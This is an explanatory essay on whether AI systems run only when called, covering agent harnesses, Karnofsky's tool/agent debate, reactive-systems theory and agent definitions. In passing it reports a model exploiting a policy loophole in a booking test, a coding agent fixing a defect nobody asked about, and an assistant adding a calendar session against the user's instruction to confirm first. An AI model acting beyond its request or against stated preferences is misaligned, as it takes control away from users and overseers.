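# Query-driven and self-initiated operation in AI systems

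## What does it mean for an AI system to run only when called?

An AI system is query-driven if it runs only when something calls it and stops once it has returned an answer. A chatbot that produces one reply per message works this way, and so does a program that looks up a route between two addresses. Other systems are self-initiated, which means that a clock, an event, another program or the system's own earlier output starts them without a new request from a person. A spam filter sorts each email as it arrives. Query-driven systems are close to the everyday idea of a tool, which does nothing until somebody uses it. Part of the debate about the safety of advanced AI has been about whether builders could keep powerful systems query-driven, and whether that would help.

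### Models, calls, runs and triggers

A language model of the kind behind today's chatbots is, on its own, a large set of numbers and a procedure that uses them to produce new text from old. It does nothing until a program sends it some text. A call is one such request, which makes the model run once and return a result. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the developer documentation for the Claude models, gives a minimal example. A few lines of code send a greeting, the name of a model and a limit on the length of the reply. The server returns "Hello!" and a "stop reason", which records why the text ended, for example because the reply was complete or had reached the limit. The exchange is then over, and by default the service does not keep the conversation, so a program that needs a second reply has to send the whole history again.

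Most products wrap the model in a harness, an ordinary program that calls the model, carries out the actions it requests and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In its example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the project. The harness combines that message with instructions and a list of available tools, and calls the model. The model responds with a request to print the README. The harness prints it, adds the contents to the text so far and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user without requesting another action. Control then returns to the user, whose next message starts the cycle again.

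Everything from the user's message to the closing reply is one run (Bolin calls it a turn). Because the model may generate requests for hundreds of actions, a run can contain many calls. The condition or event that starts a run is its trigger. In the README job, the trigger is a person's message, but a developer could instead have the harness start a run at six every morning, or whenever a certain file changes, without altering the model.

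Whether an AI system runs only when called depends on whether "system" means the model or the whole product. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating a harness and a model together. A language model by itself is always query-driven. Whether the product is depends on the harness, which is what its builders put around the model, so two products with the same model can differ in this respect.

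### The route planner

In its everyday form, the intuition is about how often a system needs prompting. *AI agents vs. AI assistants*, a 2025 IBM explainer by Hu, Downie and Finio, compares the two kinds of software to a film star's staff. The assistant books a table when the star asks for one, while the agent looks for work for the star day and night. On this account, AI assistants need a prompt for every action, and AI agents can carry on by themselves after an initial "kickoff prompt". A person still starts the agent, but it differs from an assistant in how much it does afterwards. By that standard, the README job counts as an agent's work even though a person started it and it stopped when it was done.

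The link to safety is older and owes a lot to Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a long critique from 2012. Karnofsky was then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and the Singularity Institute was a charity worried that a superhuman AI would destroy humanity. The Institute pictured such an AI as an agent pursuing a goal, so it looked for goals that would be safe to build in. Karnofsky thought it had overlooked a simpler kind of system, and gave Google Maps as an example. He wrote that Google Maps is far better than he is at planning routes, yet has no single quantity to maximise. It scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change a setting and look at another.

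Karnofsky reduced the contrast between a tool and an agent to two short instruction sets. Both first use the existing data to calculate which action would do best on some chosen measure. The tool then summarises that calculation for the user, including the action's likely effects and the other options that scored well, while the agent executes the action. Programmers can choose the tool's version wherever they can separate the calculation from the step that follows it, and Karnofsky believed they could do this with most or all modern software.

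His stated test is therefore whether a program displays the result of its calculation or executes it. Neither instruction set specifies what starts the calculation. By this definition, a program that recalculated a route every minute without being asked would be a tool if it only put the result on a screen, while one that sat idle until someone pressed a button and then drove the car would be an agent. He says that Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, was in "agent mode" on the show and would work as a tool if it merely displayed its top candidate answers with their scores. A question starts Watson in both modes, so here too the difference between tool and agent doesn't depend on what starts the calculation.

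Others read him the same way. Stuart Armstrong, in his reply *Tools versus agents*, imagines asking an AI to prevent human suffering. The AI comes up with two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. An agent might carry out the first, whereas a tool would list both and let people choose. The LessWrong forum's wiki illustrates the difference with Maps, which shows a route "instead of driving the user itself".

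The Maps example introduces the idea of waiting, which is easiest to see in an earlier email exchange between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the Institute (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Karnofsky describes a general AI that works like Maps. The user states a goal, receives instructions for reaching it, and perhaps adds a constraint and gets revised instructions, after which, Karnofsky writes, "that's it." He also sketches the program in a few lines of code. It processes the user's input, goes through a fixed list of possible actions, predicts and scores the outcome of each, and reports the one with the best score. Because the list is fixed, the program finishes, and nothing in the sketch would start it again, though Tallinn objected that someone could attach a trivial "master" program that queries it over and over.

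Tallinn did bring up waiting, suggesting that rival groups that owned such systems would feel strong pressure to cut the time each system spent "waiting for next human interaction". Karnofsky agreed that these pressures were real but replied that they did not seem very relevant to him. His reply is reasonable if a tool is defined by displaying its results, but strange if it is defined by waiting. At least some readers understood the definition to be about waiting. A commenter under *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of the argument, describes a tool as a program that someone runs each time with new inputs and that returns a decision.

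Google has since added features to Maps, the product Karnofsky chose, that fit one idea but not the other. In November 2025 it announced that Maps would warn drivers in the United States about closures and heavy traffic ahead even when they were not navigating, at first on Android phones. These warnings appear without a request and only display information. The app's chat feature, Ask Maps, waits for a request but can then take action. *Ask Maps gets more helpful with food ordering and more* (Daniel, 2026) announced that it could order food, and *Google Maps expands Ask Maps with itineraries, list search, and appointment booking* (Steele, 2026) reports that it can now also phone a business or book an appointment online for a user in the United States. By Karnofsky's test, the traffic warning is a tool and the booking feature is an agent. By a test based on waiting, the warning is an agent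 and the booking feature is a tool.

### Four properties in one phrase

Even setting aside display and execution, "runs only when called" combines at least four properties: the system is idle between calls, each call ends, the caller is a person, and the system does only what the call specifies. The 2012 route planner has all four, which is probably why it is such a persuasive example. Plenty of other software has only some of them.

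An AI system is idle between calls if it does no computation until the next request. An idle system can still have memory. Anthropic, for example, offers an optional beta feature that keeps a conversation on the server until five minutes after the last request, and storing the conversation doesn't require any computation in the meantime. But even the most passive chatbot depends on a server program that must keep running to receive the next call. "Idle" therefore describes only the part of the system that does the main work, and people can disagree about where that part begins.

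For a language model, whether each call ends is nearly the simplest of the four, since the limit on length guarantees a stop. A run has no such guarantee. Bolin explains that the Codex harness continues for as long as the model's output contains requests for action, and that when the accumulated text grows too long for the model, the harness condenses it and continues. A builder who wants a firm limit on runs has to add one. Karnofsky had a similar limit in mind when he argued that even an AI tool's process of improving itself could stop after a set number of rounds.

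It is hard to tell from a call whether a person made it. Each message that reaches the model carries a label such as "user", but the label determines how much weight the message gets, and software can also write "user" messages. In Codex, the harness routinely inserts a "user" message before the human's first one to describe the current folder and the command-line program in use. In the README job, a person made one request, but the harness made every call to the model. Someone who requires a human caller has to decide whether a person must make every call or only start the run.

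The last property, doing only what the call asked, is about scope, which is easy to confuse with whether a system displays a result or acts on it. A system that books a haircut for someone who asked for one acts in the world but stays within the request. Scope is harder to judge for intermediate steps. Critics told Karnofsky that a system might have to gather data before it could score its options, and that gathering data is already a kind of action. He answered that a tool treats its data as fixed, perhaps with a small set of safe, pre-approved ways to fetch more, and otherwise tells the user what further data would help. That works for a planner with a narrow job but gets harder with open-ended requests. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5, in a test about booking a flight, found a loophole in the policy it was supposed to apply. The model failed the test as written, but in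 Anthropic's view it had found the customer a better solution. A person had set the task and the run ended normally, but reasonable people could still disagree about whether the model had done only what the task asked.

### Five systems scored

The table scores five systems on these properties. The route planner is Google Maps as Karnofsky described it, without the newer features, and the chatbot answers messages but has no tools. Every night a clock starts the report generator, which adds up the day's sales, emails the totals to a manager and stops. The always-on assistant represents products that now monitor their owner's mail and calendar between conversations. It works under a standing instruction (one that authorises many later runs), such as "keep my week organised".

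| System | Idle between calls? | Each call ends? | Caller is a person? | Does only what the call asked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thermostat | No | No | No | Yes |
| Chatbot | Yes | Yes | Usually | Mostly |
| Nightly report generator | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Always-on personal assistant | No | Calls do, runs may not | Sometimes | Hard to say |

The thermostat does worst on the first three columns, but nobody worries about it because it can only turn the heating on or off. The report generator differs from the route planner in only one cell, and the difference is minor because the generator would do the same computation and send the same email if a clerk started it every night instead of a clock.

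Some of the scores also depend on what counts as a call. If each temperature reading counts as a call to the thermostat, then every call ends almost at once, the device is idle between readings, and two of its three failures disappear even though the device hasn't changed.

People who automate things for a living deliberately move software down this table. A system administrator commenting under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* described usually starting with a script that answers a question. Once the script does so reliably, the administrator gives it the power to act with as little human input as possible, often as a "daemon", a program that runs in the background. The commenter called this a natural progression, but said it took long experience and many errors to learn to do it without making a mess of everything. Another reader, commenting under *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity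 Institute Objection 2*, cited scripts that check servers and send mail under certain conditions as examples of existing agents. But such a script may only report what it finds, which would make it a tool by Karnofsky's test.

Careful readers can classify the same simple script in opposite ways, which is a reason to doubt the categories. Is "runs only when called" defined well enough that people who agree on how a system works would also agree on whether it has the property? And does having the property make a system any safer?

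## Why does computer science use "reactive" for systems that never stop?

Since the 1980s, computer scientists have distinguished reactive systems from transformational ones. A reactive system interacts continually with its environment, as the software that runs a telephone network does. A transformational system takes an input, computes an output and halts. This distinction looks close to the one between query-driven and other systems, but everyday talk about AI uses "reactive" in the opposite way. People call a chatbot reactive when they mean that it only responds to messages, though each call to its model is transformational in the computer science sense. Agent theorists use "reactive" differently again, for an agent's ability to respond to changes around it.

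### A compiler and a fighter aircraft

The name "reactive" comes from two Israeli computer scientists, David Harel and Amir Pnueli. In *On the Development of Reactive Systems* (1985), they used it for a broad class of systems whose behaviour engineers had no satisfactory way of describing.

A compiler, which translates code written by people into instructions for a machine, is a transformational system rather than a reactive one. It reads one file, writes another and stops. Harel explained in *Statecharts* (1987) that engineers can usually specify such a system by stating which outputs should go with which inputs. The translation may be very complicated, but engineers have good methods for breaking it into smaller translations.

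Avionics, the electronics and software of an aircraft, gave Harel much more trouble. In *Statecharts in the Making*, Harel (2009) recalls consulting one day a week at Israel Aircraft Industries, which was building a fighter called the Lavi. He would ask what happened when the pilot pressed a certain button, and the engineers would find the answer in a huge two-volume document. He would then ask whether that was still true with an infrared missile locked on a ground target, and a clause in the other volume would give a different answer. By the eighth or ninth such question, even the air force, which had ordered the plane, didn't know. Yet the same team could give him the exact algorithm for measuring the distance to a target. They had mastered the transformational parts of the aircraft, but the effect of a button depends on the system's state, and therefore on what has happened up to then.

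Harel's 1987 definition describes reactive systems as largely event-driven and includes internal as well as external events. His running example is his own wristwatch. Pressing a button switches the display from the time to the date, and if the wearer does nothing more, the watch returns to the time by itself after about two minutes. A reactive system in this sense can act without an immediate request, which is nearly the opposite of what people mean when they call a chatbot reactive.

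The distinction also doesn't depend on what starts the program. A clock starts the nightly report generator from the earlier table, but the generator is transformational because it halts when it is done. The thermostat is reactive because it keeps running.

Which side starts an interaction still matters when engineers describe a reactive system. *STATEMATE* (Harel, Lachover and colleagues, 1990), a paper on software tools for designing such systems, gives the example of a cash machine. One activity identifies the customer, another reports the balance, and the account number can flow from the first to the second. That description leaves open when the number flows, how often, and whether the first activity sends it or the second requests it. To settle these points, the designer has to describe the machine's behaviour over time.

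### How to specify an answer, and how to specify a history

A specification is a statement of what a program must do, precise enough that someone could prove whether the program does it. For a transformational system it has three parts. The precondition is what must be true of the input, the postcondition is what must be true of the output, and termination is the requirement that the program halt. Pnueli (2007), in *Specifying Biological Systems as Reactive Systems*, uses a program that adds up the first *x* odd numbers:

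y = 1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2x − 1)

The precondition is that *x* is a positive whole number, and the postcondition is y = x². For x = 4, the program computes 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. A program that squared *x* directly would also meet the specification, because the specification treats the program as a black box. Computer scientists call a program partially correct if every answer it gives is right, and totally correct if it also always gives an answer. A program that loops forever is partially correct, since it never gives a wrong answer.

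These three parts don't work for a program that has no final output. In *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, Manna and Pnueli (1990) instead treat each possible history of the program as an infinite sequence of states. If a program halts, they repeat its last state forever so that its history is also infinite. A property is a set of acceptable sequences, and a program has the property if every sequence it can produce is in the set.

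Two kinds of property are particularly important. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens, and a liveness property requires that some good thing eventually does. This sense of "safety" is technical, and the bad thing may be quite trivial. Suppose two programs, A and B, share a printer that only one of them may use at a time. Temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states, has a symbol □ for "at every moment from now on" and a symbol ◇ for "now or at some later moment". The safety property is

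□ ¬(A prints ∧ B prints)

which reads: at every moment, it is not the case that A and B are both printing. A liveness property for A is

□ (A waits → ◇ A prints)

which reads: at every moment, if A is waiting for the printer, then A prints at that moment or a later one. Manna and Pnueli use a problem of this form to show how easily a designer can specify too little. If the designer writes down only the safety property, a system that never lets anyone print will satisfy it perfectly.

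A system violates a safety property at a particular moment, so a log that runs up to that moment proves the violation. No finite log can prove that a system has violated the liveness property above, because A might still get the printer tomorrow. Engineers can avoid this problem by adding a deadline. "A prints within a minute of asking" is a safety property, because a log can show that the minute passed without A printing.

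Liveness also includes more than termination. Manna and Pnueli distinguish good things that must happen at least once, infinitely many times, or continuously from some point on. For example, a server may have to accept new connections infinitely many times, while a heating system may have to reach the right temperature and then hold it continuously.

### Who sets the pace?

*The Esterel v5 Language Primer* (Berry, 2000) divides Harel and Pnueli's category in two. Gérard Berry, who co-created Esterel, a programming language for reactive systems, calls a system interactive if the computer controls the interaction. Users ask for services, and the system delivers them when it can. He keeps "reactive" for systems that must respond at a pace set by the environment, such as the controller of an industrial process. An operating system is therefore reactive in Harel's sense but interactive in Berry's.

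The person or system that starts a computation does not always set its pace. A person starts each exchange with a chatbot but has to wait if the service is busy, so a chat server is interactive in Berry's terms. Robots and live voice models are closer to what he calls reactive, because they have to keep up with the things and people around them. Large systems usually mix the categories. Berry's example is a bank, which has transformational payroll programs, interactive access to its customer databases and reactive cash machines.

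The difference in pace affects how hard a system is to test. An aircraft's controls should be deterministic, meaning the same sequence of inputs always produces the same outputs. Interactive systems generally aren't, at least from a user's point of view. Someone who types the same commands twice into a shared computer may get different results because other people were using it in the meantime. Berry warns that such systems can be a nightmare to debug, since a fault may not reappear when someone repeats the test.

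### Does interaction go beyond algorithms?

Peter Wegner, a computer scientist at Brown University, went beyond distinguishing computing an answer from taking part in an interaction, and argued that interactive systems can do things that no algorithm can. The standard model of an algorithm is the Turing machine, an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. Its whole input is on the tape before it starts. Wegner held that driving home from work is beyond any algorithm because the driver can't know the traffic in advance. He therefore considered "interaction machines", which accept input while they run, more powerful than Turing machines. Wegner, Eberbach and Burgin later offered what they called a new and simple proof of this in *Computational Completeness of Interaction Machines and Turing Machines*.

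If Wegner were right, he would have overturned the Church–Turing thesis, roughly the claim that a Turing machine can compute anything that any mechanical procedure can. Prasse and Rittgen (1998), in *Why Church's thesis still holds*, reviewed the arguments and concluded that he had not. Cockshott and Michaelson (2007), in *Are there new models of computation*, gave two constructions against him. In the first, someone records every keystroke typed into an interactive computer over its working life, then feeds the recording to an identical computer. The second computer goes through the same states and produces the same outputs, although its entire input was on tape from the beginning. The second construction takes an ordinary Turing machine and replaces every instruction to halt with an instruction to return to the start, keeping the contents of its working tape. The result is still a Turing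 machine, but it never stops and is an interaction machine in Wegner's sense.

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, made the same case by parody. In *The Toaster-Enhanced Turing Machine*, he imagines a researcher who announces that Turing machines can't toast bread and that the field therefore needs a revolutionary new model. The obvious reply is that one can connect the Turing machine to a toaster, just as one can connect it to a keyboard or a network for interaction.

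I think that is too quick as a verdict on everything Wegner said, but it is a fair verdict on his claim about power.

The recording in Cockshott and Michaelson's first construction exists only after the interaction is over. During the interaction, later inputs may depend on earlier outputs, so nobody can write out the tape beforehand. Cockshott and Michaelson also grant Wegner's distinction some practical validity on one point. A computer cut off from all input can never hold or print more information than its initial program and memory contained, whereas a computer with a keyboard keeps taking in more. Turing machines can also be a poor notation for interactive systems. Vijay D'Silva, commenting on Aaronson's post, argued that the interesting questions about interaction get lost in the details of encoding it for a Turing machine, and Aaronson agreed that Turing machines capture some aspects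 of computation unsatisfactorily. *What is computation?* (2010) similarly holds that a Turing machine can simulate every other known model of computation but fits interactive processes less well.

### One call and the server around it

A chatbot shows how the same product can be transformational at one level and reactive at another. Let *f* stand for the model, and let u₁, u₂ and u₃ be a user's successive messages. Because each call includes the whole conversation so far, the replies are

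r₁ = f(u₁)

r₂ = f(u₁, r₁, u₂)

r₃ = f(u₁, r₁, u₂, r₂, u₃)

A model's choice of words is often partly random, but *f* is still a function if the random numbers count as part of its input. Each line describes a transformational computation. Its precondition is that the text fits within the model's limit, its postcondition is that the reply is acceptable, and it always terminates because the reply's length is capped.

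But *f* doesn't determine u₂, which the user writes after reading r₁. It also doesn't determine what happens if a second message arrives while the model is processing the first, if the connection drops during a reply, or if two people write at the same time. These questions are like Harel's about the button, and the answers depend on the server. The server is a reactive system, although the model inside it is a function. It waits for a message, calls *f*, sends the reply and waits again, much like the Turing machine that returns to its start instead of halting.

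A reasonable safety property for the server is that it never sends one person's reply to someone else, and a reasonable liveness property is that every message eventually gets a reply or an error notice. Neither is a property of *f*. If the server mixes up two users and sends each the other's reply, comparing each call's input with its output would still show two good answers. If the server loses a message before calling the model, there is no answer to inspect.

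The same problem can arise when the server delivers everything correctly. A shop's assistant might be allowed to give each customer one discount code. If a customer opens three separate chats and asks for a code in each, every reply is within the rules because each chat begins with an empty history, but the customer leaves with three codes. The inspector could read every reply, along with everything the model was given, and find nothing wrong. Harel, Lachover and colleagues say that a description of a reactive system has to relate inputs and outputs over time.

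Checking one step at a time can still be useful. The usual way to prove a safety property, which Manna and Pnueli describe, is to show that it holds at the start and that every possible step preserves it. The check has to cover whatever the property depends on, which in the shop is the number of codes each customer already has. If ordinary code in the server keeps that count and blocks a second code, the shop can prove that no customer ever gets two, whatever text the model produces. The proof needs no assumptions about the model, but it works only because a program can recognise a discount code. Writing code that recognises when a month of individually harmless answers has added up to bad advice is much harder.

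## What do agent theorists mean by taking the initiative?

Agent theory is the part of AI research that tries to define what makes a program an agent. Its definitions usually require an agent to take the initiative. Most of them concern what a system does without instructions and don't specify what starts it. A program that runs only when called can therefore still take the initiative in this sense, by responding to a request with something nobody asked for. Starting without a request isn't enough, because the program may have no choice about what to do next.

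### Four properties

Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a survey of the field, listed four properties that make up the most general sense of "agent":

- **Autonomy:** the system operates without direct intervention by people or other systems, and has some control over its actions and internal state.
- **Social ability:** it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through some kind of language.
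- **Reactivity:** it perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes there.
- **Proactiveness:** it does more than respond to its environment, and can show "goal-directed behaviour by taking the initiative".

Reactivity here means an ability the agent has, not that it belongs to Harel and Pnueli's class of reactive systems. None of the four properties specifies what starts the agent. Autonomy comes closest, but a program that runs without intervention may still have been started by a person.

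The survey opens with an imagined example of initiative. Someone is editing a file when a software assistant announces an email saying that a conference has accepted the user's paper. "Without prompting", the assistant looks into travel arrangements and soon presents the cheapest and most convenient options. The email triggered this run, but nobody told the assistant to respond to the acceptance by searching for flights, so the initiative in this example lies in the choice of task.

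Having a goal isn't enough to make a program proactive. In *Intelligent Agents*, a later textbook chapter with the same title, Wooldridge points out that programmers build goal-directed behaviour every time they write a procedure, because the procedure's postcondition is its goal. A procedure that sorts a list of names has a goal, but it does nothing until another part of the program calls it. The definition relies on the words "taking the initiative" to exclude such procedures, and neither text defines those words.

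Wooldridge thought the hard part was combining proactiveness with reactivity. Running a procedure to the end makes sense only if its environment stays the same and the reason for running it remains valid. If the conference moves online while the travel assistant is comparing flights, the assistant should stop. But it shouldn't start again every time a fare rises by a few pounds, or it will never finish. Wooldridge observed that people are bad at this too. Some managers stay with a project long after it has lost its point, while others switch between projects without finishing any. He described the problem as essentially open.

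### Objects and agents

Programmers often asked how agents differed from objects, which were already a standard way to organise software. An object bundles data with methods, the procedures that work on that data. A bank account object, for example, might hold a balance and have a method for withdrawals.

Jennings and Wooldridge explain in *Applications of Intelligent Agents* that an object controls access to its data but not whether its methods run. If another object invokes its withdrawal method, for example, the method runs. An agent, by contrast, receives a request and decides whether to act on it. Wooldridge repeats a slogan he had heard about this difference: "Objects do it for free; agents do it for money." The difference matters when different organisations have built the agents, because nobody can assume that the agents share a goal.

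The contrast between agents and objects is about whether a program can decline work, not whether it starts work. By this test, a program that sat idle until it received a request, then refused some requests, would count as an agent. Chatbots do roughly this. The model runs whenever the server calls it, as a method runs when another object invokes it, but the reply may be a refusal. Wooldridge allows for this mixture, since a programmer can write the decision about whether to act into the method itself.

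Some objects, called "active objects", also run without being invoked. Each has its own thread of control, a sequence of instructions that proceeds alongside the rest of the program. Wooldridge regards active objects as agents that may lack flexible behaviour. Running without a request was therefore already distinct from choosing flexibly what to do in the vocabulary of the 1990s.

### The payroll program

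*Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) compares about ten definitions of "agent". Franklin and Graesser repeatedly checked whether a definition would include an ordinary payroll program, which they thought a good definition should exclude. They proposed that an autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and affects what it will sense later. The agenda can be one that a designer built in.

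The payroll program fails this test both because its output doesn't normally affect its later input and because it "runs once and then goes into a coma, waiting to be called again." A spell checker that someone runs on a finished document usually fails for the same reasons. One that corrects mistakes as the user types might well pass, even though its task is the same.

The payroll program's coma between runs sounds very much like being query-driven. But Franklin and Graesser also ask, while discussing a definition from IBM, what would happen if the program called itself on a certain day of the month, and they leave the question open. By their own test, calling itself instead of waiting for a clerk wouldn't make the program an agent, because it would still be inactive between runs and its output would still have no effect on what it read next time.

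An agent does not have to start itself. Franklin and Graesser write that a software agent, "once invoked", typically runs until it decides to stop. A person started the coding agent in Bolin's README example, but the agent could still meet most of their conditions while it runs, because each action affects what the model receives next.

### A thermostat, a mail checker and a chatbot

A thermostat acts all day without a request. Franklin and Graesser count it as an agent, along with a bacterium, but concede that a definition can give strange results at its extremes. Wooldridge also counts it as an agent, but not an intelligent one. It has one rule for a cold room and one for a warm room, and its action depends only on the current reading. It has autonomy and a simple form of reactivity, but nothing that resembles initiative.

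Wooldridge reaches the same conclusion about xbiff, a small program that monitors a user's incoming email and changes an icon on the screen when there are unread messages. It is less clear whether xbiff passes Franklin and Graesser's test, because the icon affects the mailbox only if somebody notices it and reads the mail. A new email sets off both xbiff and the travel assistant, but xbiff can only change its icon, while the assistant goes on to do a job that the email didn't mention.

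The chatbot is harder to classify because it stays idle until a user sends a message but can then do something nobody requested. If a user asks for a recipe for six guests, for example, it might ask whether any of them has an allergy. Jennings and Wooldridge want proactive software to make suggestions instead of waiting to be told what to do next, and the allergy question seems to be a modest example of that.

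Recent researchers disagree about whether clarifying questions count as taking the initiative. Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026), in *Position*, divide proactive systems into anticipatory ones, which predict what a user will need, autonomous ones, which keep pursuing a goal over many steps, and mixed-initiative ones, which control whether the person or the system acts next. They put clarifying questions in the mixed-initiative group. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, exclude them because researchers usually treat them as a separate subject. There is a reasonable case for the exclusion, because the allergy question helps the chatbot do what the user asked. Pointing out that the dinner clashed with a flight in the user's calendar would have gone beyond the request.

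### A threshold for initiative

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, makes that difference part of a formal theory. In the theory, a system's behaviour *b* is proactive if

b is not commanded, and λ > θ

Here λ is readiness, a measure of how much one of the system's standing commitments needs attention now, and θ is the threshold that readiness must exceed.

Behaviour is commanded if it serves an instruction that comes from someone with authority over the system, tells the system to act, and calls for action now. A scam email that demands an urgent transfer comes from someone without that authority, so the system should treat it only as evidence of a scam. A standing instruction such as "keep my week organised" does not call for action now. On this account, it authorises later behaviour without commanding any of it, so whatever the system does under it months later can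 be proactive.

In Ferreira's main example, an assistant's microphone picks up a colleague asking its owner for a revised report by Friday. Although nobody has addressed it, the assistant records the obligation, finds that Friday is already full, books time earlier in the week and drafts an outline. All of this is proactive. It doesn't send the report, because its rules forbid outgoing messages that the owner hasn't confirmed. In a shorter example, the owner says "send the report" and the assistant also flags a scheduling conflict. Only flagging the conflict is proactive, because the owner commanded the assistant to send the report.

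The bar is generally higher when an interruption would be more disruptive, the action is riskier or the system is less certain. It is lower when the matter is urgent or doing nothing could cause harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a more discriminating version of xbiff gives an email about a changed flight a readiness of 0.6, and that the bar is 0.4 on a quiet morning and 0.8 during a meeting. The program would consider an alert in the morning but stay silent in the meeting. If the flight were leaving in an hour, the bar might drop to 0.5 even during the meeting. When readiness exceeds the bar, the system may still decide to wait or to ask.

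Ferreira also distinguishes triggers that determine what a system does from triggers that only prompt it to decide. A thermostat's threshold fixes in advance whether, when and how the device will respond, so Ferreira calls its behaviour "triggered", which is neither commanded nor proactive. The nightly report generator belongs in the same class. But a clock might wake a system every ten minutes to evaluate whether anything needs doing. What the system then does can be proactive, because the clock doesn't determine the outcome.

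By that reasoning, a person's message could wake the system just as a clock does, and the system could then evaluate everything it was keeping track of as well as the request. Ferreira's scoring of typical systems doesn't apply this reasoning. It gives a chat assistant with memory and tools no credit for deciding whether or when to act, because the assistant answers when prompted and only then. This is hard to reconcile with the "send the report" example, since a chat assistant with access to a calendar could flag the same conflict in its reply.

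A more basic difficulty with the theory is that λ and θ are hard to determine. Ferreira leaves their calculation to whoever builds the system and reports no experiments. An outside observer can't tell from an alert alone whether the program evaluated the situation or followed a fixed rule. To exclude fixed rules, Ferreira requires an evaluation that is a matter of degree and draws on more than the current input. But a mail program could add up points for the sender, the deadline and the owner's calendar, then compare the total with an adjustable threshold. This simple arithmetic would seem to meet both requirements, but few people would say the program had taken the initiative.

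### Starting, choosing and going ahead

Oh and colleagues don't try to find a single boundary. They define proactivity as behaviour that anticipates a user's needs without an explicit request, then divide its design into five choices:

- **Activation trigger:** an ongoing user request, an outside event or the system's own review prompts the search for useful work.
- **Task scope:** the work belongs to the user's current task or to a different one.
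- **Anticipation horizon:** the user needs the result now, later in the same working period or after it.
- **Processing timing:** the system works while the user is active or during a break, such as overnight.
- **Intervention depth:** the system prepares material, suggests something for review or carries it out without further confirmation.

In one of their examples, a user asks a coding agent to fix an error in how a program reads its data. While doing so, the agent finds a separate defect in the same code and fixes that too. The user started the run but didn't ask for the second repair. In another example, a calendar notification about a meeting in ten minutes prompts the agent to find the notes from the previous meeting and suggest a recap. No user request started this run, but the agent does less on its own authority than in the coding example.

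They also ran a study in which 30 people read scenarios about such assistants. In one, a user tells an assistant to always get confirmation before adding study sessions to a calendar. On day two, a notification from a language-learning app prompts the assistant to propose a session and wait for approval. On day four, a similar notification prompts it to add a session without asking. Neither session causes a conflict, so the two cases differ in how far the assistant goes.

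Across the study's scenarios, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an assistant switched from respecting such preferences to violating them, but rose by only 1.27 points after the opposite switch. Timing also had a large effect. Participants accepted 26.7% of correct help that competed with the user's ongoing work, but 97.8% of help prepared during a break, even though that help needed correcting. Participants were reacting to written scenarios and might be more or less forgiving of an assistant they used every day. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat initiative as one quantity.

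Williams makes a similar division in simpler terms in *Agent-based systems*, a set of University of Liverpool lecture notes: an agent has to choose both what action to perform and when to perform it. The table separates what starts a run from who decides what the run will do.

| | A request or rule settles what to do | The system does something nobody specified |
|---|---|---|
| **A person's request starts the run** | A route planner plots the route that the user asked for | A coding agent repairs a second defect |
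| **The run starts without a request** | A clock starts the nightly report generator | A travel assistant looks up flights after an acceptance email |

In people, what starts an action is harder to separate from the choice of what to do. Kaur and colleagues report that organisational researchers define proactive behaviour as self-initiated, future-oriented action without explicit directives. Employees don't stop between instructions, so a manager who praises someone's initiative is nearly always praising what they chose to do. Software can be idle, so what started it is a separate question from what it chose to do.

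Requiring every run to begin with a person's request would therefore rule out both systems in the bottom row of the table, including the harmless report generator, but it would not prevent the coding agent's second repair. To prevent that, a builder would have to restrict which files the agent could change or require it to ask first.

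## Does any computation really start itself?

Strictly speaking, no computation starts itself. A sceptic can turn this into an objection to the whole idea of self-initiated operation:

1. Every run has a prior cause.
2. For a computer, that cause is something like a power switch, a clock interrupt, a message or a line of code that someone wrote.
3. A run is self-initiated only if nothing outside it caused it.
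4. So no run is self-initiated, and the distinction between query-driven and self-initiated systems is empty.

Bruiger (2018) claims in *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?* that an AI shows only its programmers' intentions and priorities unless it is truly autonomous, which for Bruiger means that it maintains and defines itself as an organism does. That may well be true of ordinary software, but whose purposes a run serves is a separate question from what starts it.

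The sceptic's first two premises are hard to deny, as a close look at a scheduled job shows. The trouble is in the third.

### A report at two in the morning

Suppose a shop has a Linux server that emails a sales report every night at two, with a language model writing the summary. Months ago, an employee set this up by saving one line in a table:

`0 2 * * * /home/shop/report`

The line means "at minute 0 of hour 2, every day, run this program". The table belongs to cron, a program that runs in the background and starts scheduled jobs. Between the hardware and the model, roughly the following happens:

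1. A counter in the hardware goes up at a steady rate. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Clock sources, Clock events, sched_clock() and delay timers*, it should ideally never stop while the system is running. A 32-bit counter at 100 MHz returns to zero after about 43 seconds, so the kernel, the core of the operating system, has to allow for that.
2. The kernel takes the time at which some program wants to wake up, converts it into a number and writes the number into a hardware timer. At that time the timer fires an interrupt, a signal that makes the processor drop what it is doing and run a kernel routine.
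3. The kernel wakes cron, which compares every line in its tables with the current minute. NetBSD's *cron(8)*, the manual for another version of the program, describes it as waking up every minute. That makes 1,440 checks a day, and only one of them matches the employee's line.
4. At two o'clock cron starts the report program, which adds up the day's sales and sends the totals to the model. This is the call. The model has done nothing for the shop since the night before.
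5. The model returns its summary, the program emails it and halts, and cron goes back to sleep.

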